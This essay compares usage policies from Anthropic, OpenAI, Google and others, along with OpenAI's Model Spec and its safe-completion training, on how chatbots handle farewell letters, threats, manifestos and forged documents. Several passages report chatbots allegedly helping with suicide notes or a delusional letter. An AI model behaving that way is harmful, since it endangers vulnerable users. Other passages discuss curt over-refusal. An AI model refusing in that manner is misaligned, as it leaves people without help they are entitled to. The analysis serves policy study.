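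In June 2024 Anthropic also told customers not to "depict support" for violent extremists. Taken literally, that could have stopped a novelist from writing a few lines of a killer's manifesto, because those lines would depict such support. The current rule prohibits providing "material support", a phrase used in American counterterrorism law, and doesn't apply to the novelist's lines.

Anthropic's headings changed too. In 2023 the company grouped its prohibitions under types of "content", such as "Violent, hateful, or threatening content". The June 2024 heading for self-harm and bullying still ended in "Content", but the current one ends in "Conduct". "Conduct" is a better word for harmful artifacts, since the problem with a forged payslip is how somebody uses it. The examples in the self-harm clause still describe content.

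Anthropic's announcements explain little of this. *Usage policy update* (2025) says the aim of that year's revision was "greater clarity and detail", and its summary of changes covers cybersecurity, politics, law enforcement and high-risk uses. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says most of the latest changes were also meant to clarify existing rules.

OpenAI's rules first named specific kinds of products and later moved toward general terms. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build "Tweet and Instagram generators". It added content guidelines that November, moved to what it called "an outcomes-based approach" in October 2022, and merged its rules on content and uses in February 2023. The current policy, in force since November 20, 2026, is mostly a bare list. Customers may not use OpenAI's services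 for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", for the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide, for "terrorism or violence", or for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation".

These phrases were already in the policy a year earlier. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on October 29 of that year, has the same wording on threats, suicide and violence, and captures by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company policies, contain the same clause on fraud. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on training rival models, national security, high-stakes uses, access through intermediaries, and children and teens. On self-harm, the rules for teens forbid exposing minors to age-inappropriate content such as graphic self-harm, but a 13-year-old's farewell letter need not be graphic. OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits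 when it revised the policy, and it left the main clause on suicide unchanged.

### The policies compared

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) binds users, while its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* describes the outputs Google wants Gemini to avoid. In the table, "named" means the document mentions that kind of text or something very close to it.

| Document | Farewell letter | Violent manifesto | Threat | Forged payslip |
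|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for users | General verb: "facilitate" | General verbs: "incite", "promote" | General verb: "intimidate"; extortion is named | Named: "falsified documents" |
| OpenAI, for users | General term: "facilitation" | General term: "terrorism or violence" | Named: "threats" | General terms: "deceit, fraud" |
| Google, for users | General verb: "facilitates" | General term: "incitement of violence" | General term: "intimidation" | General term: "frauds" |
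| Google, for Gemini's outputs | Not evidently covered | Nearly named: "calls to attack, injure or kill" | Named: "threats against individuals or groups" | Not evidently covered |

None of the four documents mentions farewell letters. Google tells users not to generate content that "facilitates self-harm" but doesn't elaborate. The guidelines for Gemini rule out outputs that "encourage or enable" dangerous activities, giving instructions for suicide as an example. The draft for Jonathan Gavalas might count as encouragement, but an ordinary goodbye doesn't enable a dangerous activity, so a model that followed these guidelines literally could write one.

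The guidelines also have no rule on forgery as such. They prohibit factual inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's "health, safety or finances". A payslip with an invented salary is inaccurate, and a landlord who relies on it may lose money. But Google's examples are bad medical information and false disaster alerts, which do harm when a reader believes what the chatbot tells them, so Google probably didn't write this rule with payslips in mind.

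Smaller companies usually use general verbs too. *Acceptable use policy*, from the business-software company Writer, forbade customers in a version archived in March 2024 to "describe, encourage, support, or provide instructions on how to harm people", and counted self-harm and bullying as harm. Anthropic's 2023 policy had nearly the same verbs in its clause on violence, though Anthropic has since dropped "describe". That verb is far too broad for a tool that people use to write, because crime novelists describe people being harmed all the time.

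Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has an even longer list of verbs. Users must not "engage in, promote, generate, contribute to, encourage, plan, incite, or further" unlawful activity or content, such as violence or terrorism. The eight verbs cover most kinds of involvement, but the ban applies only to what is "unlawful", and the law on manifestos differs between countries. Publishing praise for a past massacre can be a crime in Britain and protected speech in the United States. People can also download Llama and run it on their own computers, where Meta can't see what they ask for, so it may never learn of a violation.

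### A rule about purpose

Usage policies mostly regulate the customer's purpose. Anthropic says its policy "focuses on how our products and services are used". Google uses the phrase "in order to deceive" in four of its five examples of misleading activity, and may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. So if a tenant and a screenwriter asked for identical payslips, only the tenant who meant to fool a landlord would break the rules.

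This distinction is right, and it matches the law of forgery. But it helps a model very little, because the two requests may look identical and neither customer has to explain their purpose. The policy doesn't list signs of a dishonest purpose or include instructions for when the model can't tell. A company has to deal with that elsewhere, in a behavior specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec and in its classifiers. Most of those classifiers assess the output, although a usage policy is about intent.

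Anthropic acknowledges that its automatic safeguards won't always match its rules. It tells customers that its products may block some outputs, but that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". A screenwriter whose request for a payslip is blocked has done nothing wrong. Conversely, a fraudster who gets a blank payslip layout from the model and types in a false salary has broken the policy, even though every reply from the model was reasonable.

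A rule about purpose is more useful to someone reviewing an account after the fact. The confidentiality agreements that ChatGPT wrote for the fake lawyers looked ordinary, but the scammers had also asked it for false attorney records. Anyone who saw both could tell what the agreements were for. OpenAI then had clear grounds under the policy to close the accounts and didn't have to decide whether any single agreement was harmful.

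The companies differ in how much certainty they require before acting. Until this November, Anthropic's policy let it suspend a customer if it learned of a violation. Now, as Rijo points out, it only has to suspect one. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the company acting once it has confirmed a violation. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to identify possible violations, notifies the user, and may restrict the account if the violations continue. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect anyone.

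Acting on suspicion makes sense for threats and forgeries, because their purpose often can't be proved until there is a victim. But some innocent novelists and trainers will also come under suspicion. Anthropic has softened the change by adding the options of warning a customer or limiting their access before suspending it. (The 2023 policy also allowed for a warning, but the June 2024 one did not.) Google and OpenAI let users appeal, which matters a great deal under a rule about purpose, because often only the user can explain what a text was for.

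These penalties make little sense when the request is for a farewell letter. Closing a scammer's account stops the scam, at least until he opens another, but closing a suicidal teenager's account punishes her for being in danger and may cut off a conversation in which she had begun to say so. OpenAI seems to recognize this in practice. It says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it revokes access when it detects someone trying to plan violence, but that with users at risk of self-harm it aims to calm the situation and guide them to real-world help. Its usage policy, however, lists threats and the facilitation of suicide one after the other, as if they were the same sort of offense.

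A rule on customers also can't govern what a model offers unasked, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam Raine's suicide note. Google's guidelines for Gemini are better in this respect because they cover what the chatbot writes, whoever proposed it. Unfortunately, the only example they give on suicide is instructions for it.

### General verbs or named texts

Companies have good reasons to prefer general verbs. Nobody can list every text that might do harm, and a list goes out of date. OpenAI's 2021 rule against tweet generators probably looked sensible when people mainly feared floods of automated posts. Today it would forbid something that millions of people do with chatbots for ordinary reasons. A verb such as "defraud" or "intimidate" describes the harm, so it applies to any kind of text used to cause it.

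A list can also suggest that anything missing from it is allowed. Anthropic names financial and employment records but not medical ones, so a student who wanted a forged doctor's note could argue that it is allowed. Many names for types of document are also too broad, since a ban on manifestos or farewell letters would also forbid harmless ones.

The main argument for naming texts is that people need to know the rules. Few fraudsters will stop because a policy mentions payslips, but usage policies also bind the businesses that build products on a company's models, and most of those businesses want to comply. A start-up that makes a companion chatbot has to decide what to test before launch. If the self-harm clause mentions only methods and concealment, the start-up will test for those and may never think to ask the chatbot for a goodbye letter.

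Naming the forbidden kind of text also helps reviewers decide similar cases the same way. Two reviewers will probably agree about a payslip if the policy forbids "falsified documents", but they may disagree about a letter if the only wording they have is "facilitate suicide". The outcome for the user will then depend on which reviewer handles the case.

AI companies already accept much of this argument for other harms. Anthropic's rules against networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites were once spread across several sections. After it found state media outlets and commercial firms using Claude to run such networks, it gathered the rules into one section with examples such as fake reviews and sockpuppets (accounts that pretend to belong to independent people). Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that its rewrite added no new policies, just simpler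 language and clear examples. Both companies kept their general rules and listed the examples under them. This leaves few loopholes, because a text that isn't among the examples still has to satisfy the general rule.

Companies that host finished content tend to be more specific about suicide. YouTube's *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy* lists content that glorifies suicide, instructions, and content aimed at minors separately, so Google can write a more detailed rule than the two words in its AI policy. BandLab, a platform for making and sharing music, explicitly names suicide notes. Its *Self-Harm* policy bars content that shares plans or encouragement for suicide, "including suicide pacts, notes or challenges".

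A host has an easier job, because the text is already finished and is about to reach an audience. Even so, BandLab's rule could catch a songwriter who has written a song in the form of a farewell. JanitorAI, a service where people chat with characters that other users have created, tries to avoid arguments about purpose. Under its self-harm rule, "intent, tone, or claims of humor" do not excuse forbidden content. The rule still allows a character to have a history of self-harm in a serious story that doesn't glamorize it. Naming the forbidden content reduces the judgment a rule needs, but somebody still has to decide whether the story is serious.

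There is no good evidence yet that naming a type of text in a usage policy changes what models do. In the payslip experiment by Ren and colleagues, the two Claude models avoided the edit more consistently than GPT-6 Astra. This is weak evidence for the effect of Anthropic's clause on falsified documents, which has no equivalent in OpenAI's policy, because Muse Spark, a Meta model, did as well as the Claude models, and a model's training influences its replies far more than terms written for customers. A better test would compare how reviewers at one company decided the same cases before and after a clause changed.

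The best wording differs among the four texts. A policy should name forged documents, as Anthropic's does, because the word "falsified" already excludes genuine payslips and film props, and a short note on fiction would settle any remaining doubt. For threats, a policy can name either the text or the act. For manifestos, it should prohibit urging or celebrating violence rather than manifestos themselves, since most manifestos do neither.

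Farewell letters need an example that describes the writer's situation and not just the type of text. Anthropic could add an example to its self-harm clause, such as "helping a person who may be suicidal to write a goodbye letter", and address it to businesses that build products on Claude, so that it doesn't read as a threat to the person in danger. The start-up with the companion chatbot would then know what to test. A hospice that uses Claude to help patients write to their grandchildren could carry on as before, although it would have good reason to make sure a nurse or counselor hears about any patient who seems to be planning a suicide.

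## Editing a text the user has already written

Many people come to a chatbot with a text they have already written. Editing makes up almost a quarter of the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Emma's parents allege that she worked on her "Funeral" document for a month with Gemini's help. The researchers who tested models on payslips and doctors' notes also supplied the files and asked only for changes.

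OpenAI's Model Spec has a special rule for transformations, which include translating, summarizing and correcting a text that the user supplies. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, 2025, a model may transform some texts that it must refuse to write. OpenAI has updated the Spec at least three times since then. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of October 29, 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values, including harm minimization.

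The rule on transformations has probably changed little. It isn't mentioned in the summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, or in the October 2026 summary reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newest version with an older one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". Still, a small edit to a rule this detailed could matter a good deal.

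### Prohibited, restricted and sensitive content

The Spec divides disallowed content into three classes, which differ in what a model may do with a copy that the user provides.

| Class | Examples | May a model write it? | May a model transform the user's copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | No |
| Restricted | Information hazards, sensitive personal data | No | Yes, within limits |
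| Sensitive | Erotica, gore | Only in suitable contexts, such as medicine or history | Yes, within limits |

Sexual content involving minors is the only content that OpenAI classifies as prohibited. OpenAI says it kept this category so small to give users as much freedom as possible.

OpenAI strictly limits the restricted content a model may write, but is fairly relaxed about text that already exists. The model refuses a historian who asks for a working bomb recipe, as it would anyone else, because OpenAI allows no exception for historical or educational purposes. But if he pastes in an old sabotage manual and asks what it contains, the model may summarize it.

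Neither a loving farewell letter nor a payslip obviously belongs to any of the three classes, so a model needs no special permission to correct the spelling in either. If it should decline, the reason has to come from a different rule.

### The limits of the exception

OpenAI wants its models to help with "limited requests" to rework or analyze text the user has provided. Its list of acceptable tasks includes translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar.

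Everything in the model's output has to come from the user's text. The model may not add disallowed material, refine dangerous details or work out missing parts. It also may not clarify or correct instructions for something harmful or illegal, so it has to leave any mistakes in them. The user has to supply the text itself, not just a title or a link. These rules apply even when the user has a good reason, such as research that requires the missing step.

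The exception covers information, not actions, so a model can't do something forbidden just because the user describes it as a translation. It also overrides only the rules on restricted and sensitive content, so the Spec's other rules, including those on self-harm and crime, still apply.

OpenAI gives two examples of requests a model should accept. One user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it. Another uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. Both examples are about information, and neither text would frighten or deceive its recipient.

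The original rule was much broader. In its first draft of the Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI instructed models never to refuse to transform or analyze text the user had supplied. OpenAI pointed out in *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the draft, that a security firm might want phishing emails to train its filters, while scammers could use the same emails to do harm. Taken literally, though, the draft would have had a model tidy up a scammer's clumsy email. By February 2025 the Spec had its three classes, according to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

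The draft also seems to have treated self-harm as an information hazard. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz proposed splitting the draft's rule on information hazards into one rule for catastrophic risks and another for information that enables or encourages self-harm. By October 2025 the Spec had a separate rule on self-harm, which the transformation exception can't override.

### Polishing a farewell letter

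Under the self-harm rule, a model must not "encourage or enable self-harm". This is a root rule, so no user or developer can switch it off. OpenAI wants a supportive reply whenever the context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if the user never mentions suicide. In one of its examples, a user who has lost his job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary household item. The model should respond to his distress instead of telling him where to buy the item.

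If a letter suggests that its writer is planning suicide, the self-harm rule overrides the exception. Both are root rules, but OpenAI limited the exception so that it gives way to rules like this one. Even if the two did conflict, OpenAI instructs the model to default to inaction when root rules conflict. Here, inaction should mean leaving the letter unedited while continuing to talk to the writer, because the Spec's guidance on mental health says a model should never change or quit the conversation.

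The model therefore has to read the letter as evidence about its writer. This fits OpenAI's general approach to pasted text, in which any instructions have no authority but still count as information.

The word "enable" is the weak point because it is unclear whether correcting someone's commas enables a suicide, or "facilitates" one under a usage policy. The examples under the self-harm rule involve a question about methods, the household item, delusions and mania, but no letters. A model that had learned from those examples might express concern, give a crisis line number, then return a corrected letter. OpenAI could rule this out by adding an example in which a user at risk asks for help with a goodbye.

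OpenAI's rule is clearer about letters that contain a delusion. Since October 2025, it has also covered signs of delusions and mania, and a model should not affirm or escalate an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. If a user brought ChatGPT a letter like the one Gemini allegedly drafted for Jonathan Gavalas, making the letter more eloquent would strengthen the belief, even if every idea in it came from the user.

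OpenAI added further principles for teenagers in December 2025. When there is a credible risk, the model should encourage a teenager to involve parents or other trusted adults and refuse to help conceal harm. In a conversation like Emma's, a model that followed these principles would try to involve an adult instead of improving the document.

The dying mother who wants help with birthday letters should be able to get it. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and nothing in her letters suggests suicide.

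In letters that fall between these cases, it is unclear whether the writer is in danger. A kind question about how the writer is doing would help, but the Spec makes this awkward. In its rule on illicit behavior, OpenAI says a model should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The rule makes sense for suspected crimes, because criminals would lie and innocent people would resent the question. It would be a mistake to apply it to a farewell letter, because a suicidal person may well answer honestly, and the guidance on mental health encourages models to explore what a user is experiencing.

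### Polishing a threat

The Spec's rule against abuse does little to stop threats. By default, models should avoid gratuitous abuse and harassment of individuals, but a user can override this rule with an explicit request if no other principle forbids the result. OpenAI's example is a user who asks the model to insult him for fun, which is harmless because he is the target. But if this were the only relevant rule, a man could also override it by asking for help abusing his former girlfriend.

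The rule on illicit behavior is much stronger. It is a root rule and forbids "improvements to user-provided plans". A model must also refuse when a user indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same help in another context. OpenAI illustrates this with a question about the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should calculate the volume for someone who only asks the question, but not for someone who says he is building the bomb and needs to buy enough explosives.

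This is a sensible way to handle harmful artifacts, since the right response depends largely on the user's purpose. If a man pastes in a threat and says he is about to email it to his former girlfriend, the model should refuse to edit it, because the transformation exception can't override the rule on illicit behavior.

The Pirkkala checklist would fall under the same rule. Putting the user's bullet points in order would improve a plan for a stabbing, even though formatting is on OpenAI's list of acceptable transformations. Under the rule on imminent harm, models should also try to prevent such harm when they identify a dangerous situation. OpenAI's examples are mostly dangers to the user, such as a gas leak or unsteady scaffolding, but the wording doesn't limit the rule to the user's safety.

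Requests without a stated purpose are harder. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the help, the model should assume good intentions and comply. A threatening letter with no explanation might come from a novel or a police file. But a letter that names a real person, gives her address and sets a deadline is some evidence of intent, and the model shouldn't ignore it just because the user said only "fix the grammar".

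In the payslip experiment, GPT-6 Astra refused to raise the salary only when the user mentioned a loan application. That is very close to what one would expect from a model that follows the Spec, since a model that refuses only when the user reveals a dishonest purpose will help everyone who keeps quiet about it. The experiment was too small to prove that the Spec caused the pattern. OpenAI's own tests are unlikely to settle the question either, because most of the 596 prompts described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) are simple everyday scenarios.

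Under a separate rule on violent propaganda, a model must not create content that "praises, endorses, or aids" extremist agendas that promote violence. OpenAI's example is a pamphlet urging young people to join ISIS. Adding a disclaimer doesn't make the pamphlet acceptable, but the rule allows critical or factual discussion in news, history and education. If propaganda counts as sensitive content, like gore, a model may correct the grammar of a pamphlet it must not write. If it doesn't, the ban on aiding extremists rules out the correction too. The second reading gives a better result when the user wants to hand the pamphlet out, but a bad one when the user is a court translator.

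### Does the reasoning work for harmful artifacts?

OpenAI's two main reasons for the exception are that transforming a text the user already has adds very little risk, and that many simpler tools can also translate, format or spell-check it. Both are arguments about uplift, and they work fairly well for a recipe that the user can already read.

These reasons are weaker when the user can't read the text. Someone who has a recipe in a language he doesn't know can't get the information from it, so a translation could teach him a great deal. The first reason then fails, and the exception depends on whether other translation tools are available.

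For other texts, the effect depends on the kind of edit and on who is asking for it.

| Edit | Bomb recipe | Threat | Farewell letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify or summarize | Adds little | Helps a moderator or the victim's lawyer | Can show a relative how urgent the danger is |
| Translate | Opens it to someone who couldn't read it | Helps the victim understand it, or the sender frighten someone abroad | Helps a relative understand it, or the writer say goodbye |
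| Correct the grammar | Adds little | Can make the sender seem more capable | Gives the writer a clean copy, which may feel final |
| Fill a gap or fix a mistake | Can make a useless recipe work | Can add a demand or a deadline | Can settle a worry that was holding the writer back |

OpenAI's second reason applies to threats as well. A word processor will correct the spelling in a threat, and nobody expects it to refuse. The correction hardly matters for a short, crude threat, but it matters more for an extortionist who is writing in a second language or wants to sound like a lawyer. Even then, free tools are good enough that a refusal would often only inconvenience the extortionist.

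A farewell letter is different because someone who asks a chatbot to look over a goodbye to their parents may want to know whether it is good enough, as well as whether the spelling is correct. If the chatbot returns a smoother version with a compliment, the writer has a reader's approval and one less reason to wait. Unlike a spell-checker, a chatbot can give that approval, and it can also recognize what the letter means. Editing the letter without responding to its meaning wastes a chance to help.

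An existing text is therefore a poor reason for reassurance. If the text is a recipe, the dangerous information is already out. But a user who has written a farewell letter has gone further toward suicide than someone who has only thought about writing one, so the model should be more careful.

### Translators, moderators and worried relatives

A rule against working with any threatening or suicidal text would still be a serious mistake. A moderator may have thousands of reported posts to sort. A lawyer may need a dated summary of several hundred messages from a stalker to help her client get a restraining order. A father may find a letter in his daughter's room, in a language he reads badly, and need to know within minutes what it says. OpenAI mentions content moderation and annotation among the legitimate uses of the exception, and the father's need is more urgent than either.

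None of these people wrote the text, and they want to understand it so that they can stop the harm. Classifying and summarizing the text help them do that, and a sender seldom needs either. Improving the grammar mainly helps a sender, since a victim has no reason to make a threat read more smoothly. Translation can help either side, so the model has to look for signs of who wrote the text and who will read the result.

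There are exceptions, such as a novelist's editor who wants a fictional threat polished or a photographer who wants a firmer letter about an unpaid $4,000 invoice. The surrounding story or the lawful demand usually makes it clear that these requests are fine.

A good rule would let models explain, classify and translate harmful texts for people who are trying to respond to them. A model should check such a text against the rules on self-harm and crime before improving it for someone who might use it. The father should get his translation immediately, along with advice on staying with his daughter and getting urgent help. If the model refused because the letter was about suicide, it would withhold information that might save her life.

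### A neighbor's politics and a doctor's signature

The Spec has some rules and examples about texts that do harm without teaching anything dangerous. OpenAI forbids content specifically designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. In one example, a user asks for a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbor named John to turn him against the mayor. The model should decline and offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at John personally.

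John's letter is objectionable because of what it would do to one reader, which is clear from the request. It contains no hazardous information. OpenAI's rule still allows persuasion for a broad audience, such as a speech in favor of a candidate. A rule on threats could similarly forbid text meant to frighten a particular person while allowing other angry letters.

OpenAI classes manipulative content as restricted, so the exception allows a model to transform it if the user provides it. If the neighbor writes his own letter to John, the model can apparently correct its grammar but can't add new appeals to John's insecurities. That limit is reasonable in principle but hard to apply, because making a sentence about someone's weakness clearer usually also makes it more effective.

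In one example, a well-intentioned user asks how to copy a doctor's signature so that an insurer will approve a claim faster. The model should decline but offer help with the legitimate goal, for example by explaining how to appeal the insurer's decision or approach the hospital's billing department. This is a good reply because a patient with a slow claim needs the money and can pursue it without forging a signature.

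The signature example is easy partly because the user says what the signature is for. If he uploaded a doctor's note and asked only for a new date, he would reveal much less. In Yadav and Yadav's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5 altered nearly every sample note. Those notes were only templates, but the result suggests that the lesson of the example doesn't apply to plain requests for edits.

OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves some harm to other safeguards. It says violations such as spamming and scamming are hard to prevent through the model's behavior because they concern "how content is used after it is generated", so it deals with them mainly through monitoring and action against accounts. It also notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to the text later.

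This division of labor is reasonable for spam and for many forgeries, where a reviewer can compare dozens of requests from one account, but it is too slow for a farewell letter. By the time a reviewer looks at the conversation, the writer may already have acted on the decision writing the letter helped to settle.

### Edits under Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude instead has Claude consider whether it would be doing harm directly or only facilitating it, and how much difference its help would make. Both factors favor helping edit a threat, because the sender decides whether to use the edited version and had already written one he could have sent. Anthropic's approach could therefore be about as lenient toward small edits as OpenAI's exception.

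An advantage of this approach is that it takes the amount of help into account. Correcting two spelling mistakes in a blackmail letter adds almost nothing, whereas reorganizing it around the victim's worst fears makes Claude responsible for much of its effect, even though the user supplied every fact. Judging only by where the material came from could miss that difference. The disadvantage is that similar requests may get different answers because so much depends on judgment.

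The distinction between direct and facilitated harm is least useful for suicide notes. A locksmith who teaches a class is less to blame for a later burglary because the burglar chose to commit it. But a person in a suicidal crisis is choosing under great distress, and many who survive are glad they did, so their choice is a much weaker excuse for whoever helped with the note. Claude should give that excuse little weight and treat a request to polish the note as a reason to help the writer stay alive.

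## Refusing, helping in part, or writing something else

A model that declines to write or polish a text still has to reply, and a poor reply can leave the user worse off. OpenAI used to train its models to either help in full or refuse, but since August 2025 it has also trained them to help in part. Partial help suits hazardous information much better than farewell letters and threats, because leaving something out of a letter or threat seldom makes it safe.

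### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training treats every request as either safe or unsafe. A developer collects requests of both kinds and pairs each safe one with a helpful reply and each unsafe one with a refusal. The model learns to imitate these replies. It then answers new requests, and a grader rewards it for refusing the unsafe ones and helping with the rest, which makes similar replies more likely.

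*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version that OpenAI used for its o3 model. The company gave a model each request with the relevant safety rules and had it consult the rules before answering. A second model discarded answers that broke them. OpenAI then trained o3 on the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them, but removed the rules from the requests so that o3 had to learn the rules.

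o3 still had to decide whether each request was acceptable, and small differences in tone could change its decision. Yuan and colleagues show its replies to two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material found in fireworks. o3 answered one in full because it looked like an engineering problem. It refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious, in a single line. The details were equally dangerous in both cases, so at least one of the replies was wrong.

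The refusals were often crude too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical. When a user had expressed distress, the model sometimes said it was sorry to hear that and declined in the same sentence. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), o3 gave flat refusals on sensitive topics far more often than other models, while Claude models usually included some explanation. A curt refusal does no harm to a fraudster who wants a fake payslip, but it might discourage a person who has just admitted to feeling suicidal from reaching out again.

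### Grading the reply

OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion training, teaches a model to give as much help as is judged safe instead of flatly refusing. The model first learns to choose among three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. One grader then scores each reply for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

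*Reward = helpfulness × safety*

The safety score depends on how well the reply follows OpenAI's content policy. A reply can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's well-being and goals indirectly, for example by explaining the refusal and offering a good alternative.

Suppose a user asks how to carry out a dangerous procedure. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A one-line refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with safety advice might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give explanations like that one. (These scores are only illustrative.)

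OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime, changing the test from whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but it may not give a usable method. As in the Model Spec, the model should still refuse if the user states an intention to do harm.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. These two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. There, the new method made replies safer when intent was unclear. Overall safety on other prompts was about the same, though it fell slightly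 on malicious prompts about crime. The new method's safe replies to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

When the newer models made mistakes, the mistakes were usually less serious. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Human reviewers who compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of cases and o3 in 32%.

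This is strong evidence that the method works for hazardous information. We can infer very little from it about farewell letters, because the results covered only illicit behavior, erotica, hate and sensitive personal information, not self-harm.

OpenAI has since extended the approach to suicide and violence. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice when something a user said earlier changes the meaning of a later request. The company also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious danger from one conversation to another for a limited time. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so these percentages don't show how often ChatGPT still responds unsafely in such conversations.

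OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure of how models handle hard requests. It also reports gains on self-harm and violence tests in which no single message reveals what the user intends. These tests are much closer to the problem of harmful artifacts than the 2025 experiments were, since a request for a goodbye letter may be alarming only because of earlier messages. Outside OpenAI, *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers its refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

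### When a shorter version is no safer

OpenAI distinguishes "safe, bounded responses" from actionable steps for carrying out violence. If a user asks for a bomb recipe, for example, a model can explain why an explosive is unstable but leave out the quantities. A student still learns some chemistry from the reply, which lacks the detail needed to build the bomb.

A farewell letter has no technical details, such as quantities, that the model could leave out to make it safer. If the model cuts the letter from a page to three lines, it is still a goodbye, and the writer may feel they have just as little left to do. A vaguer threat can be more frightening than a detailed one, because the recipient has to imagine what the sender might do. A short manifesto may spread further than a long one. Leaving fields blank in a fake payslip does protect a lender a little, but only until somebody fills them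 in.

The reward formula could handle this, because a model can earn a high helpfulness score by offering something other than what the user asked for. But the result depends on what the safety grader counts as a violation. If its policy covers only suicide methods and encouragement, a tender, well-written farewell letter might score 1 for both safety and helpfulness, and the maximum reward would teach the model to write it. The letter would earn no reward if the policy also treated writing it for someone at risk as a violation.

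The Model Spec has no goodbye-letter example, but using one in training could also settle this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies, which the company uses to teach its models how to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, among other things.

It is also hard to reward a model for asking a question. In OpenAI's method, the graders look at the prompt and the model's reply. A question about who a letter is for may look unhelpful to them, because its benefit comes only when the user answers.

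*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models that handle both text and images to ask about unclear requests, reports a related problem. The researchers had borrowed a reward that favored short exchanges, and it discouraged the model from asking questions at exactly the points where a request was risky. They kept a small bonus for brevity:

*Bonus = (maximum turns − turns used) ÷ (maximum turns − 1)*

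With a limit of three turns, a model that uses one gets the full bonus, and a model that uses all three gets none. The researchers gave safety far more weight than this bonus and penalized the model for refusing harmless requests. When they gave that penalty about as much weight as safety, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with dangerous requests. A company that wants its chatbot to ask about a farewell letter has to make sure its training doesn't penalize the extra turn.

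### Offering a different text

If a model asks who a farewell letter is for and the answer suggests that the user is considering suicide, it should stop helping with the letter and encourage them to contact someone immediately. It can also offer to help them write to someone about their pain, for example a short message telling a sister that things have become unbearable and asking her to come over tonight.

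Both texts let the writer explain how they feel, but in the message to the sister they also ask for an answer, and she can act on it. Adam Raine had said he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. If he had sent them a message about how bad things were, they would have had a chance to respond while he was alive. In an immediate emergency, though, this message can take too long to write, and the person should call a crisis line or emergency services first.

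When a user asks for a threat, the model can instead write a lawful complaint in which the sender describes what happened, asks for something specific and names a consequence they are entitled to pursue, as the photographer did in her first letter about her unpaid invoice. If a man wants to frighten a former partner who has told him to stop contacting her, the model should not write even a polite letter, and should talk with him about his anger instead.

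An AI can write a forceful, lawful essay for someone with a political grievance, but not if he has described plans for an attack, because he could publish the essay as his manifesto on the day of the attack. When a user asks for a forged document, a template marked as a sample meets most honest needs.

The model should be open about what it is doing. If a user asks for a goodbye letter and the model presents a hopeful letter as the one they wanted, it has misled them, and they may well notice. It is better for the model to say plainly that it won't help with the goodbye letter and offer to help the user tell someone what is happening. Some people will find this patronizing and leave, which is a real drawback, but a disguised substitute would probably drive away many of the same people and give the rest a reason to distrust the offer of help.

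### Testing supportive refusals

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) studied whether a refusal could follow the methods that crisis workers and counselors use. In their refusals, the model declines kindly, suggests a small step to calm the person, refers them to outside help, and closes with brief encouragement.

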